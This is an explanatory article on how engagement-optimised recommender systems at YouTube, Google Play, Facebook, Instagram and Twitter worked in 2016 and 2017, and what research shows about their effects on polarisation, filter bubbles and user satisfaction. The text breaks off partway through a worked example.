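# Engagement-optimised recommendation in 2016 and 2017 and its effects on users: filter bubbles, polarisation and wellbeing

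## How platforms recommended content in 2016 and 2017, and how its effects can be studied

A recommender system is software that uses predictions about a user to choose which items to show them and in what order. By 2016, these systems picked the videos YouTube suggested next, the apps on the front page of Google's store and the posts at the top of a Facebook feed. During 2016 and 2017, the largest platforms extended and rebuilt their recommender systems. Twitter and Instagram moved away from the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and several companies replaced older statistical methods with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The systems mostly predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour towards an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching.

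Meanwhile, researchers and the public asked more urgently whether this software cut people off from opposing views, set them against one another or made them unhappy. Much of the available evidence could not answer these questions because it measured the use of a platform as a whole or predated the new systems.

### Selecting candidates, then ranking them

A large platform has too many items to assess each one whenever someone opens the app. Google Play offered more than a million apps in 2016, and *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) puts the time available for an answer at about ten milliseconds. Engineers therefore split the work into two steps. The first, called retrieval or candidate generation, quickly cuts the catalogue down to a short list, usually with a mixture of trained models and hand-written rules. In the second, called ranking, a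 slower model scores every candidate, and the app displays the candidates from the highest score down. In Google Play, the score was the estimated probability that the user would install the app, given their device and the hour of the day.

YouTube divided the work the same way. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described one neural network for each step. According to The Morning Paper's summary for programmers, also titled *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, the candidate network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred, and the ranking network scores these on hundreds of signals, with expected watch time as its target. Online shops also worked this way. *Telepath* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) described a retrieval module and a ranking module at the Chinese retailer JD.com.

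A social feed starts from a smaller pool, because the user has already done much of the selecting by choosing friends or accounts to follow. Twitter engineers Zhuang, Thiagarajan and Sweeney (2019) reported in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow* that their system still scored thousands of tweets per user.

### What deep learning changed

Before deep learning, rankers usually used logistic regression, which multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It misses combinations of signals unless an engineer writes each one in by hand. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a signal that equals 1 only if the user has installed Netflix and the app on offer is Pandora. Thousands of such combinations let a model memorise which things go together, but they don't help with a pair that never occurred in the training data. As Twitter's engineers added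 hundreds and then thousands of signals, their hand-made combinations and shallow decision trees no longer captured all the interactions that mattered.

A neural network handles this with embeddings, which represent each category in the data, such as a language or an app, as a short list of numbers (32 of them in Google Play's case). The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the network's predictions. Apps that appeal to the same people tend to end up with similar numbers, so the network can make a reasonable prediction about a user and an app that don't appear together in the data. But when users have narrow tastes and there is little data, the network can predict some interest in nearly everything, which makes its recommendations less relevant.

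Cheng and colleagues' answer was to train both kinds of model together and add their outputs:

P(install | x) = σ( w₁ · [x, φ(x)] + w₂ · a + b )

Here x is the list of signals, φ(x) the hand-made combinations, and a the output of the neural network's last layer. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are learned in training. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The training data held more than 500 billion examples, each consisting of one app shown to one user and a label for whether the user installed it.

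Google then compared three rankers on live traffic for three weeks, giving each to a random 1% of users. The combined model raised installations from the store's main page by 3.9% over a well-tuned logistic regression, and the neural network alone raised them by 2.9%. The neural network alone had predicted slightly worse than the regression on logged data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a live system can try new recommendations and learn from the responses, which a fixed log does not allow.

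A gain of 3.9% is worth a great deal to an app store, but deep learning was refining an existing practice. Platforms ranked by predicted behaviour before they used neural networks, so a study of "the algorithm" in these years may concern a system with or without them.

### Adoption, platform by platform

Facebook moved to a ranked feed in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*. Well before 2016, its engineers also replaced the original ranking formula, EdgeRank, with a machine-learned ranker that used close to 100,000 weighted factors, as MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* reported. It is less clear when Facebook began using neural networks in the News Feed, its main stream of posts. In TechTarget's *How Facebook uses deep learning models to engage users*, an engineer named Tulloch credited deep learning with real improvements in ranking.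 *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (2018), by Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, lists News Feed among the services that ran on multi-layer neural networks but does not give a starting date.

Google's two deep recommenders, for YouTube and for Google Play, were already in service when the company described them in 2016.

Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in February 2016. According to Saudi Gazette's *What you need to know about Twitter’s algorithmic timeline*, the first version moved about a dozen tweets to the top on average. The feature was off by default at launch, but Twitter planned to switch it on over the following weeks and let users turn it off again. Zhuang and colleagues report that the ranking initially used logistic regression, hand-made combinations and shallow trees, and that Twitter used deep learning from 2017. BigDATAwire's *Twitter Ranking Tweets With Machine Learning*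 (2017) dates the public announcement of the deep-learning ranker to the week of 10 May 2017.

Instagram, which Facebook owned, announced its ranked feed on 15 March 2016. *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (Instagram, 2016) lists three considerations: the likely interest of the post, the user's relationship with the person posting, and how recent the post is. Every post would remain in the feed, but the new order would affect which posts people saw, because by the company's own figure they missed 70% of their feeds on average. Owen (2016) reported for Harvard's Nieman Foundation that the ranked feed had reached all users by 7 June. Instagram did not publish its method, but in *How Facebook's Master Algorithm Powers the Social Network* (Mims, 2017), Facebook's head of applied machine learning recalls that three or four engineers cloned the News Feed algorithm and adapted it in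 less than five weeks.

### Two votes in 2016

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union, and on 8 November American voters elected Donald Trump. Both results surprised many observers, and some blamed social media. In the popular argument, as *Social media echo chambers and political polarization* describes it, platforms let like-minded people find one another. Ranking algorithms then filter out opposing views, creating a filter bubble, in which algorithmic personalisation narrows what a user sees. Publishers also learn that clickbait and hyper-partisan stories pay. The timing seemed to fit, since Twitter had introduced its ranked timeline four months before the British vote and Instagram's had reached all users about two weeks before it. Research at the time gave the argument less support than its popularity suggested. *Dealing with digital misinformation*, which covers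 the Brexit debate on Facebook, attributes the clusters of like-minded users chiefly to the users' own search for agreeable material and mentions the News Feed algorithm only as a possible contributor.

The published record only partly establishes which rankers were running at the time of the two votes. Twitter's did not yet use deep learning, while YouTube's did, at least by the time of the American election. Outsiders cannot tell whether Facebook's or Instagram's did. Deep learning therefore could not have swayed either vote through Twitter's ranker, and any claim that it did so through Facebook's is undocumented.

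### The age of the data

The studies available in 2016 and 2017 used data from earlier years. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) analysed the browsing histories of 50,000 American news readers. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) traced how political news reached Facebook users. *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well-Being* (Shakya and Christakis, 2017) matched survey answers about health and life satisfaction with records of Facebook activity. The most direct test of a ranked feed from these years began in 2016, but its results on political content became public only in 2021, in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021).

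| Study | Dates of the data | Published | What the data record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues | July 2014 to January 2015 | May 2015 | News that friends shared, that the feed showed and that users clicked |
| Flaxman and colleagues | March to May 2013 | March 2016 | Web pages visited, and the route to each news story |
| Shakya and Christakis | 2013, 2014 and 2015 | 2017 | Survey answers, with counts of likes, link clicks and status updates |
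| Huszár and colleagues | Experiment begun in 2016; tweets from April to August 2020 | 2021 | Tweets seen in ranked and in chronological timelines |

The gap matters most for the study by Flaxman and colleagues, whose data end almost three years before Twitter had a ranked timeline. Their "social" category also combines Facebook and Twitter with web-based e-mail, so some of its traffic had not passed through a ranked feed. Facebook was already using machine learning to rank its feed when Bakshy and colleagues took their measurements. Their figures therefore do describe an engagement ranker, though possibly a simpler one than users had two years later.

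Newer data may not show how platforms ranked content in 2016 and 2017, because platforms constantly revise their rankers. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* notes that Twitter's algorithm during the 2016 election could have differed substantially from the one that Huszár and colleagues measured in 2020. Their results are the best available on Twitter's ranking, but they are an uncertain guide to what it did in its first year.

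### Three comparisons

Every claim about an effect rests on a comparison. Social media researchers have mostly used three kinds, each suited to a different question, and much confusion in the debate came from mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

Many studies compare people who use a platform with people who do not, or heavy users with light ones. Shakya and Christakis did the latter, testing whether people who clicked and posted more on Facebook reported worse health and lower satisfaction a year later. These comparisons are hard to interpret because unhappy people may simply use Facebook more. Researchers can avoid this problem by paying a random group to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks. The result then reflects the whole platform, including messages from friends, holiday photographs, advertisements and time taken from sleep or company, as well as any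 effect of the ranking. It is relevant to whether people should use the platform, but it does not isolate the recommender's effect. Even if people were happier after leaving Facebook, a chronological version might have affected their happiness just as much, more or less.

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need to change the ranking while keeping the rest of the platform the same. The cleanest way is a holdout group, a set of users chosen at random who do not receive a new feature. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline, it kept 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. By the time of the analysis, this group included nearly two million accounts active each day, and Huszár and colleagues compared it with a sample of 4% of the other users. Because users were assigned at random, the ranked timeline probably caused any large difference between the groups. Twitter has let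 users choose between the two timelines since 2016, but comparing people by their choice would not isolate the effect, because those who switch are unlikely to resemble those who leave the setting alone.

Huszár and colleagues state two limits of this method. First, people in the holdout group follow people outside it, so they see tweets that reached those others through ranking. This makes the groups more alike, and the measured differences are probably smaller than the true ones. Second, Twitter had used differences between the groups to improve its ranker, so the ranked timeline kept changing, partly in response to the experiment itself. The ranked timeline also adds some tweets from accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison covers new material as well as a new order. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because newest-first order favours whoever posts most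 often.

Holdouts were not unusual for the companies. Google Play's three-week trial worked on the same principle and measured installations. Outsiders could not run such experiments in 2016 and 2017, and the companies seldom published results on politics or mood. Researchers have since found ways to make the comparison with users' help. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* used readers' own ratings of tweets to compare Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline.

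The remaining approach studies a single ranked feed and separates the software's selection from the user's. Bakshy and colleagues used Facebook's own records to measure the share of political news from the opposing side in everything a user's friends posted, in what the user saw in the News Feed, and in what the user clicked. A drop between what friends posted and what the user saw is attributed to the ranking, and a further drop in what the user clicked is attributed to the user. This method needs a record of what the platform could have shown, which normally only the platform has, but it doesn't need an experiment.

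Ranking and user choice are harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. What people see depends on how far they scroll and how often they visit as well as on the order of the posts, so the share attributed to ranking includes some effects of the user's own behaviour. The ranker also bases its predictions on earlier behaviour. If someone has skipped opposing articles for a year and the feed now places such articles lower, this method attributes the lost exposure to the ranking, although the user's past choices contributed to it.

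## Engagement as the goal of ranking, and whether it is what users want

Rankers use past behaviour to decide what to show next because platforms can record behaviour in bulk. A company funded by advertising wants to keep people entertained so that they stay, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that this aim is too broad to help software choose between two posts. The software needs a quantity it can predict for each user and item, and engagement provides one. Defenders of ranking by engagement add that people engage with what they like. Critics reply that people can click on a post, spend time on it and reply to it without wanting it.

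### Behaviour, satisfaction and considered preference

A click records a user's decision to open an item, made before seeing what is inside. Watch time records how long the user then stayed. Reactions (likes, emojis, comments and shares) usually come after the user has seen something of the item, and they range in effort from a tap to a typed paragraph. A return visit, such as opening the app again the next day, reflects engagement with the platform as a whole. Return visits matter a great deal to the business, but they happen late and cannot be attributed to any single post. Companies therefore use them mainly to compare versions of a ranker, and rank individual items by quicker signals.

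Satisfaction is the user's judgement of an item after seeing it. Considered preference is what the user would choose to see if they thought about it away from the feed. Someone might spend twenty minutes following a quarrel between strangers over a parking space, enjoy it, and still tell a researcher who asked that they didn't want more quarrels in their feed. The platform's logs would record only the time they spent, not their enjoyment or their answer.

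Economists distinguish between the preferences people *reveal* through behaviour and those they *state* in surveys. They have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do, or may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. Surveys are still the usual way to study satisfaction and considered preference, because usage logs are not a reliable record of either.

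### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube originally designed its search results and suggestions to get views, which rewarded whatever attracted clicks. In a 2012 blog post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company explained that it now favoured videos people watched over those they clicked and abandoned. It was open about its commercial aim. Viewers were watching more than four billion hours a month, but YouTube saw plenty of room to grow because the average household spent several hours a day watching television. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, recalled in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20% when the company began using watch time in its recommendations.

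The 2016 neural ranker's training reflected the same choice because, Covington and Adams wrote, ranking by click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click, "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete". They also acknowledged that they rarely observe whether a user is satisfied and have to infer it from noisy signals.

Each of their training examples is one impression, meaning one video shown on one user's screen. If the user clicked, the example also includes the number of seconds they watched. Ordinary logistic regression on these examples would estimate the probability of a click. Covington and Adams used logistic regression but weighted each clicked impression in proportion to its watch time and gave each unclicked one a weight of one, so their model estimates watch time instead.

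To see why, take N impressions that look identical to the model, so that it must give them all the same probability p. Of these, k led to a click, and the viewers watched S seconds in total. Training looks for the p that makes this penalty as small as possible:

penalty = −S · log(p) − (N − k) · log(1 − p)

The first term comes from the clicked impressions, whose weights add up to S, and the second from the N − k unclicked ones. The penalty is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when S/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranging gives the odds, the ratio of p to 1 − p:

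p / (1 − p) = S / (N − k) = (S/N) · 1 / (1 − k/N)

Here S/N is the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and k/N is the click rate. When few people click, the last factor is close to 1 and the odds are close to the average watch time. Logistic regression calculates the logarithm of the odds as an intermediate step. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, an online derivation with simulations, explains that YouTube's live system takes the exponential of that number and ranks videos by the result, without converting it into a probability.

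With 1,000 impressions, 20 clicks and 2,400 seconds watched, the learned odds are 2,400 divided by the 980 impressions without a click, or about 2.45. The true average is 2,400/1,000, or 2.4 seconds, so the estimate is 2% too high. If half of all impressions led to a click, the divisor would be 500 instead of 1,000, and the estimate would be double the true average. The simulations in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* show the same pattern. With 100,000 impressions and a click rate of 0.1%, the estimate was within about 0.1% of the true average. At a click rate of 50%, the estimate was 12.6 seconds, while the true average was 6.3.

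The error can also put videos in the wrong order. A video that half the viewers click, with a true average of 100 seconds per impression, would score 200. Another that 5% click, with a true average of 150 seconds, would score about 158 and rank below it. The method therefore suits a page of thumbnails, where viewers click only a small share of what they are shown. It works much less well for a feed that plays videos automatically, and engineers have adapted it to such feeds by replacing the click with a rarer event, such as watching past a set length.

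Ranking by watch time instead of clicks can demote videos with misleading titles. Suppose two videos each get 1,000 impressions. The first has a shocking thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 20 seconds on average. The second gets 30 clicks, and its viewers watch for 200 seconds on average. A click ranker puts the first on top, because its click rate is 10% against 3%. The watch-time ranker divides the total seconds watched by the number of impressions that weren't clicked. It scores the first at 2,000/900, or about 2.2, and the second at 6,000/970, or about 6.2, so it puts the second on top.

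Watch time has its own bias, because people tend to spend longer on longer videos. A one-minute clip that shows how to fix a tap can get at most 60 seconds per viewer, however useful it is, while an hour-long broadcast that people abandon after five minutes gets 300 seconds. Using watch time removed much of the reward for deception, but it is still a measure of attention rather than of how much viewers valued the video.

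### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

A post on Facebook can attract several kinds of engagement at once, so the company needed a way to add them up. In outline, a ranker of this type predicts how likely the user is to take each action, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(emoji reaction) + w₃ · P(comment) + w₄ · P(share) + …

The probabilities come from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Most of what is known about their choices comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

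Facebook added five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") to the like button in early 2016. Starting in 2017, its ranker treated a reaction as worth five likes, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook had misleadingly announced in early 2017 that reactions would affect ranking slightly more than likes (The Next Web, *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s*, 2017).

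Some accounts date the factor of five to late 2017 instead, but the two dates probably refer to two decisions, first to use the factor in ranking and later to use it in a metric. Reactions outweighed likes in ranking from February 2017, and Merrill and Oremus place the factor of five in that year without naming a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 that included the same factor in a new metric for 2018.

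One employee wrote that the extra weight, by favouring "controversial" posts, could accidentally let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the common account that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. It argued that all five emojis had the same weight, so a birth announcement covered in hearts got the same lift as a post that enraged people. The totals support this objection. According to an internal document from 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry clicks would have supplied about 2 billion points a week, against 55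 billion from "love". But a feed ranks posts one at a time, so angry clicks could still decide the position of the posts on which they were concentrated.

Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. In November, Facebook decided to make MSI the goal of the News Feed, and staff built the first version in little over a month. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, gave a different reason in public, saying that watching video passively was worse for people's wellbeing than contact with friends and family. He said he expected time on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found both motives in the company's documents.

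The December note set one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and 30 for a "significant" comment, which meant at least five different words or other text units. When the people involved were not close, the points were multiplied by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. Before any such reduction, a post with 200 likes scores 200, while a post with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 significant comments scores 360 (10 + 50 + 300) from only 30 interactions. If all 30 came from strangers, the second post would score 108.

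Facebook did ask users about the weights, surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries on which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It found that the person mattered more than the type of interaction. It also used experiments in which some people's posts received extra likes or comments, and estimated how much more those people went on to post. The points therefore partly reflect how well each kind of feedback encourages people to keep posting. They are weak evidence of whether a reader wanted to see the post. In a similar criticism, Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, told Metz that the note did not mention asking users about the content itself.

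The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but an internal note from 2019 cited by Metz lists time spent viewing the News Feed among the gains. In the company's surveys in the summer of 2018, however, many users said that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

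Facebook took until September 2020 to remove the angry reaction from the calculation.

| Date | Points for "like" | Points for "angry" | Points for "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| During 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The 2018 row follows Merrill and Oremus, who report that Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four. Techdirt says it cut only "angry", but that conflicts with Metz's report that all reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. Staff had proposed separate weights that year, but the company dropped a worldwide change at the last minute because it preferred not to rank one emotion above another. When Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and they remained as active as before. At least for this signal, Facebook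 could have had the benefit years earlier without reducing engagement.

### The influence of the most active users

Adding up clicks and comments gives the most weight to the people who click and comment most. Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2020 that Facebook's integrity staff had worried about this since 2017. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had far more influence on the system than someone who interacted with 15. Some of the most active accounts also behaved more like automated or coordinated operations than like ordinary people.

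A team under Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led work on the integrity of the News Feed, proposed a remedy called "Sparing Sharing". It would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Because such users were common at both political extremes, people nearer the middle would have gained influence. Executives objected that it would also punish harmless enthusiasts, such as the very keen supporters of a Girl Scout troop's cookies. Zuckerberg approved a version with its weighting cut by 80%.

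Personalisation does not fully protect less active users from this. The model learns about everyone from examples that come mostly from active users, and it can treat the engagement a post has already received as a sign that the next person will engage too. The executives had a point, since a heavy user's likes are still real. But when a platform adds up behaviour across people, the total mainly reflects what its busiest users do, which may not be what most users want.

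### The argument that engagement reveals preference

The case for engagement ranking rests on the economists' idea that people's choices are better evidence of their preferences than what they say. On this view, people open, watch and reply to the things they prefer, so a ranker that predicts these actions also predicts preferences. A platform that first shows people the items they are most likely to engage with therefore gives them more of what they want.

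Usage figures support the view that people want ranked feeds, since one would expect them to use the feeds less if they disliked them. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe internal Facebook slides from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?". The employee who wrote them called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because use of the feed dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off. Twitter's internal experiments also found that people spent more time on the ranked timeline than on the chronological one.

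The argument first assumes that users know what they are choosing. Clickbait breaks this assumption, because the user chooses a headline and receives something else. Defenders can answer that a platform only needs to look at what happens after the click, and YouTube's experience supports them. The company judged its recommendations to have improved even though views fell by a fifth, which suggests that many of the lost clicks had been poor evidence of what viewers wanted.

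This answer works less well for comments and reactions, where later behaviour can be as ambiguous as the first click. People often comment to complain. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, a Facebook researcher noted in December 2019 that these users did not realise the ranker counted their complaint as meaningful engagement and would show them similar posts. Zuckerberg once told a user that they could click "angry" to signal dislike, although at the time this had the opposite effect on the feed.

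The argument also depends on a person having one settled set of preferences. People sometimes spend forty minutes on a phone they meant to check for two, which gives reason to doubt this. In 2016 Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, was leading a campaign called Time Well Spent, which held that technology companies should judge their products by whether people were glad of the time they had spent on them. Zuckerberg borrowed the phrase when he introduced MSI in January 2018. *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016), by Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen, similarly told engineers at the conference where YouTube presented its neural ranker that they should listen to what users say as well as watch what they do, since someone who wants to eat better or exercise more needs recommendations that differ from their present habits.

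Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan expressed this objection as a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). The user in the model has an impulsive side, which responds to the next item, and a reflective side, which weighs the session against other uses of the time. When an item tempts the impulsive side, the user carries on, even if the reflective side would have stopped. The platform aims only to make the user happy, but it can observe only engagement.

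In the model, users stay longer when items become more worthwhile, which leaves them better off, but also when items merely become harder to resist, which leaves them worse off. Session length is the same in both cases, so a well-meaning platform that maximises it can harm users without noticing. The model shows only that this is possible, and research on compulsive use examines how often it happens.

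Defenders of engagement ranking can reasonably reply that people who regret their visits will eventually stop making them. A platform that ranks for return visits over months would then have a reason to respect users' reflective side. Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this, since a user who foresees losing an evening may decide not to open the app at all. But the correction is slow, and it is weak for anyone whose friends, clubs or customers are on the platform, because they would lose much more by leaving than they lose to the bad evenings. Another reply is that the platform should not be the judge of a user's better self. Ekstrand and Willemsen can readily accept this, because they want the user to be the judge.

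Finally, a choice shows what someone prefers among the options in front of them. Harris compared designers to magicians who arrange a menu and let the audience choose freely from it. A user who watches the best of ten poor videos has not shown that they like poor videos, but the ranker will record the watch and offer more like it. Users can get around the menu to some extent by searching, following new accounts or leaving, and a ranker can test unfamiliar items to learn whether people like them. The drop in use without ranking shows that people use a ranked feed more than an unranked one, but it cannot show how either compares with feeds that nobody has offered them.

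"Is Ranking Good?" described another drawback of this kind. A good ranker hides posts from acquaintances who have little in common with the user, so accepting a friend request has almost no downside. People then add friends they hardly know and share fewer personal things with that audience. Ranking had changed what friends posted as well as the order in which posts appeared, so behaviour on the feed no longer showed what people would have chosen if their friends had kept posting as before. Colleagues disputed this in comments on the slides.

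### Asking users directly

Several platforms responded to these objections by adding surveys to their ranking. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The paper that its engineers published that year gives expected watch time as the ranker's target, so it is hard to say how much the surveys counted at first. According to Goodrow's 2021 account, YouTube asked some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counted only time on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict how the many viewers who never answered would have rated videos.

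Such predictions have become common. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many of the platforms had built models of survey answers into their rankers, and that doing so could improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. This suggests that user satisfaction and profit may go together. Rankers still rely mainly on engagement, partly because platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict.

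The other reason for ranking by engagement is money. A Facebook report from December 2019 said that users had told the company what they wanted to see more of, and that it had ignored them for "business reasons". In spring 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact".

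### Twitter's ranking against readers' own ratings

Outside researchers can rarely compare what a ranker selects with what users say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, reports an experiment that made this comparison on Twitter without the company's help. The data come from February 2023. By then, Twitter's ranker combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for two minutes or more.

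The researchers recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each person's ranked timeline, covering the screen so the person could not read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the first ten from the person's chronological timeline. Participants then rated all the tweets in one random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

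The differences below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings varied in the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
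| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that users wanted the tweets the ranker chose only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political choices less. "People get what they want" is therefore a weak defence of the ranker for tweets in general and, on average, wrong for political ones. Readers of the ranked timeline also reported more of every emotion measured, including anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, reasoning that good moods bring people back.

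The contrast looks smaller in percentages. Milli and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, so more than half were angry in both. Tweets hostile to the other side made up 46% of political tweets in the ranked timeline and 38% in the chronological one. The ranked timeline also showed readers more tweets from their political opponents, at 16% of its political tweets compared with 11%.

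The experiment gives stronger evidence about what the ranker selects than about how this affects people. Participants rated every tweet one by one, whereas a normal user would scroll past many, and the experiment captured a single moment. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Years of ranking had also influenced whom people followed and what they wrote, so the ranker had indirectly affected the chronological timeline too. Despite these limits, the experiment shows a gap between engagement and users' stated wishes in 2023, though the gap may have been wider or narrower in 2016.

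Later work suggests a partial explanation for the gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X, as Twitter is now called, in September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about values such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values (a correlation of 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1), but among those posts, the ranker tended to promote the ones that matched less well (−0.15).

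Replies are a likely reason that X's ranker showed people posts that did not match their values. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that the researchers recorded, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats who argued with posts they disagreed with may have caused the ranker to show them more. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs an experimental test, and their records of personal engagement come from only 149 people. The explanation is consistent with what Facebook's staff had reported about comments some years earlier.

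If the problem is that ranking learns from users' reactions, ranking by their stated preferences seems the obvious fix. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and keeping the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own selection, and they left readers happier.

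Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking by readers' stated preferences may therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. The new selection also made no significant difference, compared with Twitter's, to how readers felt about either side afterwards.

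The study's conclusions are limited by its pool of twenty tweets, about half of which the ranker had picked for engagement. Civil posts from the other side were scarce in this pool, and users might have welcomed them if there had been thousands of tweets to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the selection became much less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's own side. Research on Facebook that defined groups by race or religion also found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. The wish to avoid the other side may be specific to politics, where people seem to hold it on reflection as well as on impulse.

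## Filter bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure

A feed can lean to one side because the user's friends mostly agree with one another, because the ranking software has learned what the user likes, or because the user skips posts from the other side. In 2016 and 2017, people often called all of this a "filter bubble". The causes need separate names because changing the ranking software can only correct the part of the lean that the software caused.

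### Definitions and a hard case

Selective exposure is people's own preference for material that agrees with them, and it is much older than social media. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, trace the first data on it to the American election campaign of 1940, when Democrats were more likely to come across the Democratic campaign and Republicans the Republican one. They also report some evidence that people seek out agreement, but much less evidence that they avoid disagreement.

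An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly meet opinions like their own, whatever the cause. A village where everyone reads the same party newspaper is an example. A narrowing of what someone sees is a filter bubble only if algorithmic personalisation causes it. Researchers can identify an echo chamber by counting the opinions that reach someone, but to identify a filter bubble they also need to know what would have reached that person without personalisation. Either can occur without the other. If personalised ranking cuts the share of opposing views in a feed from 60% to 50%, it has narrowed the feed, but the user is not in an echo chamber because they still see both sides equally.

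A feed is harder to classify when it is one-sided for several reasons at once. For example, a hypothetical liberal called Dana has friends who share 100 political articles in a week, 30 of them from conservative sources. Her feed shows her 40 of the articles, including 8 conservative ones, and she opens 10, only 1 of them conservative.

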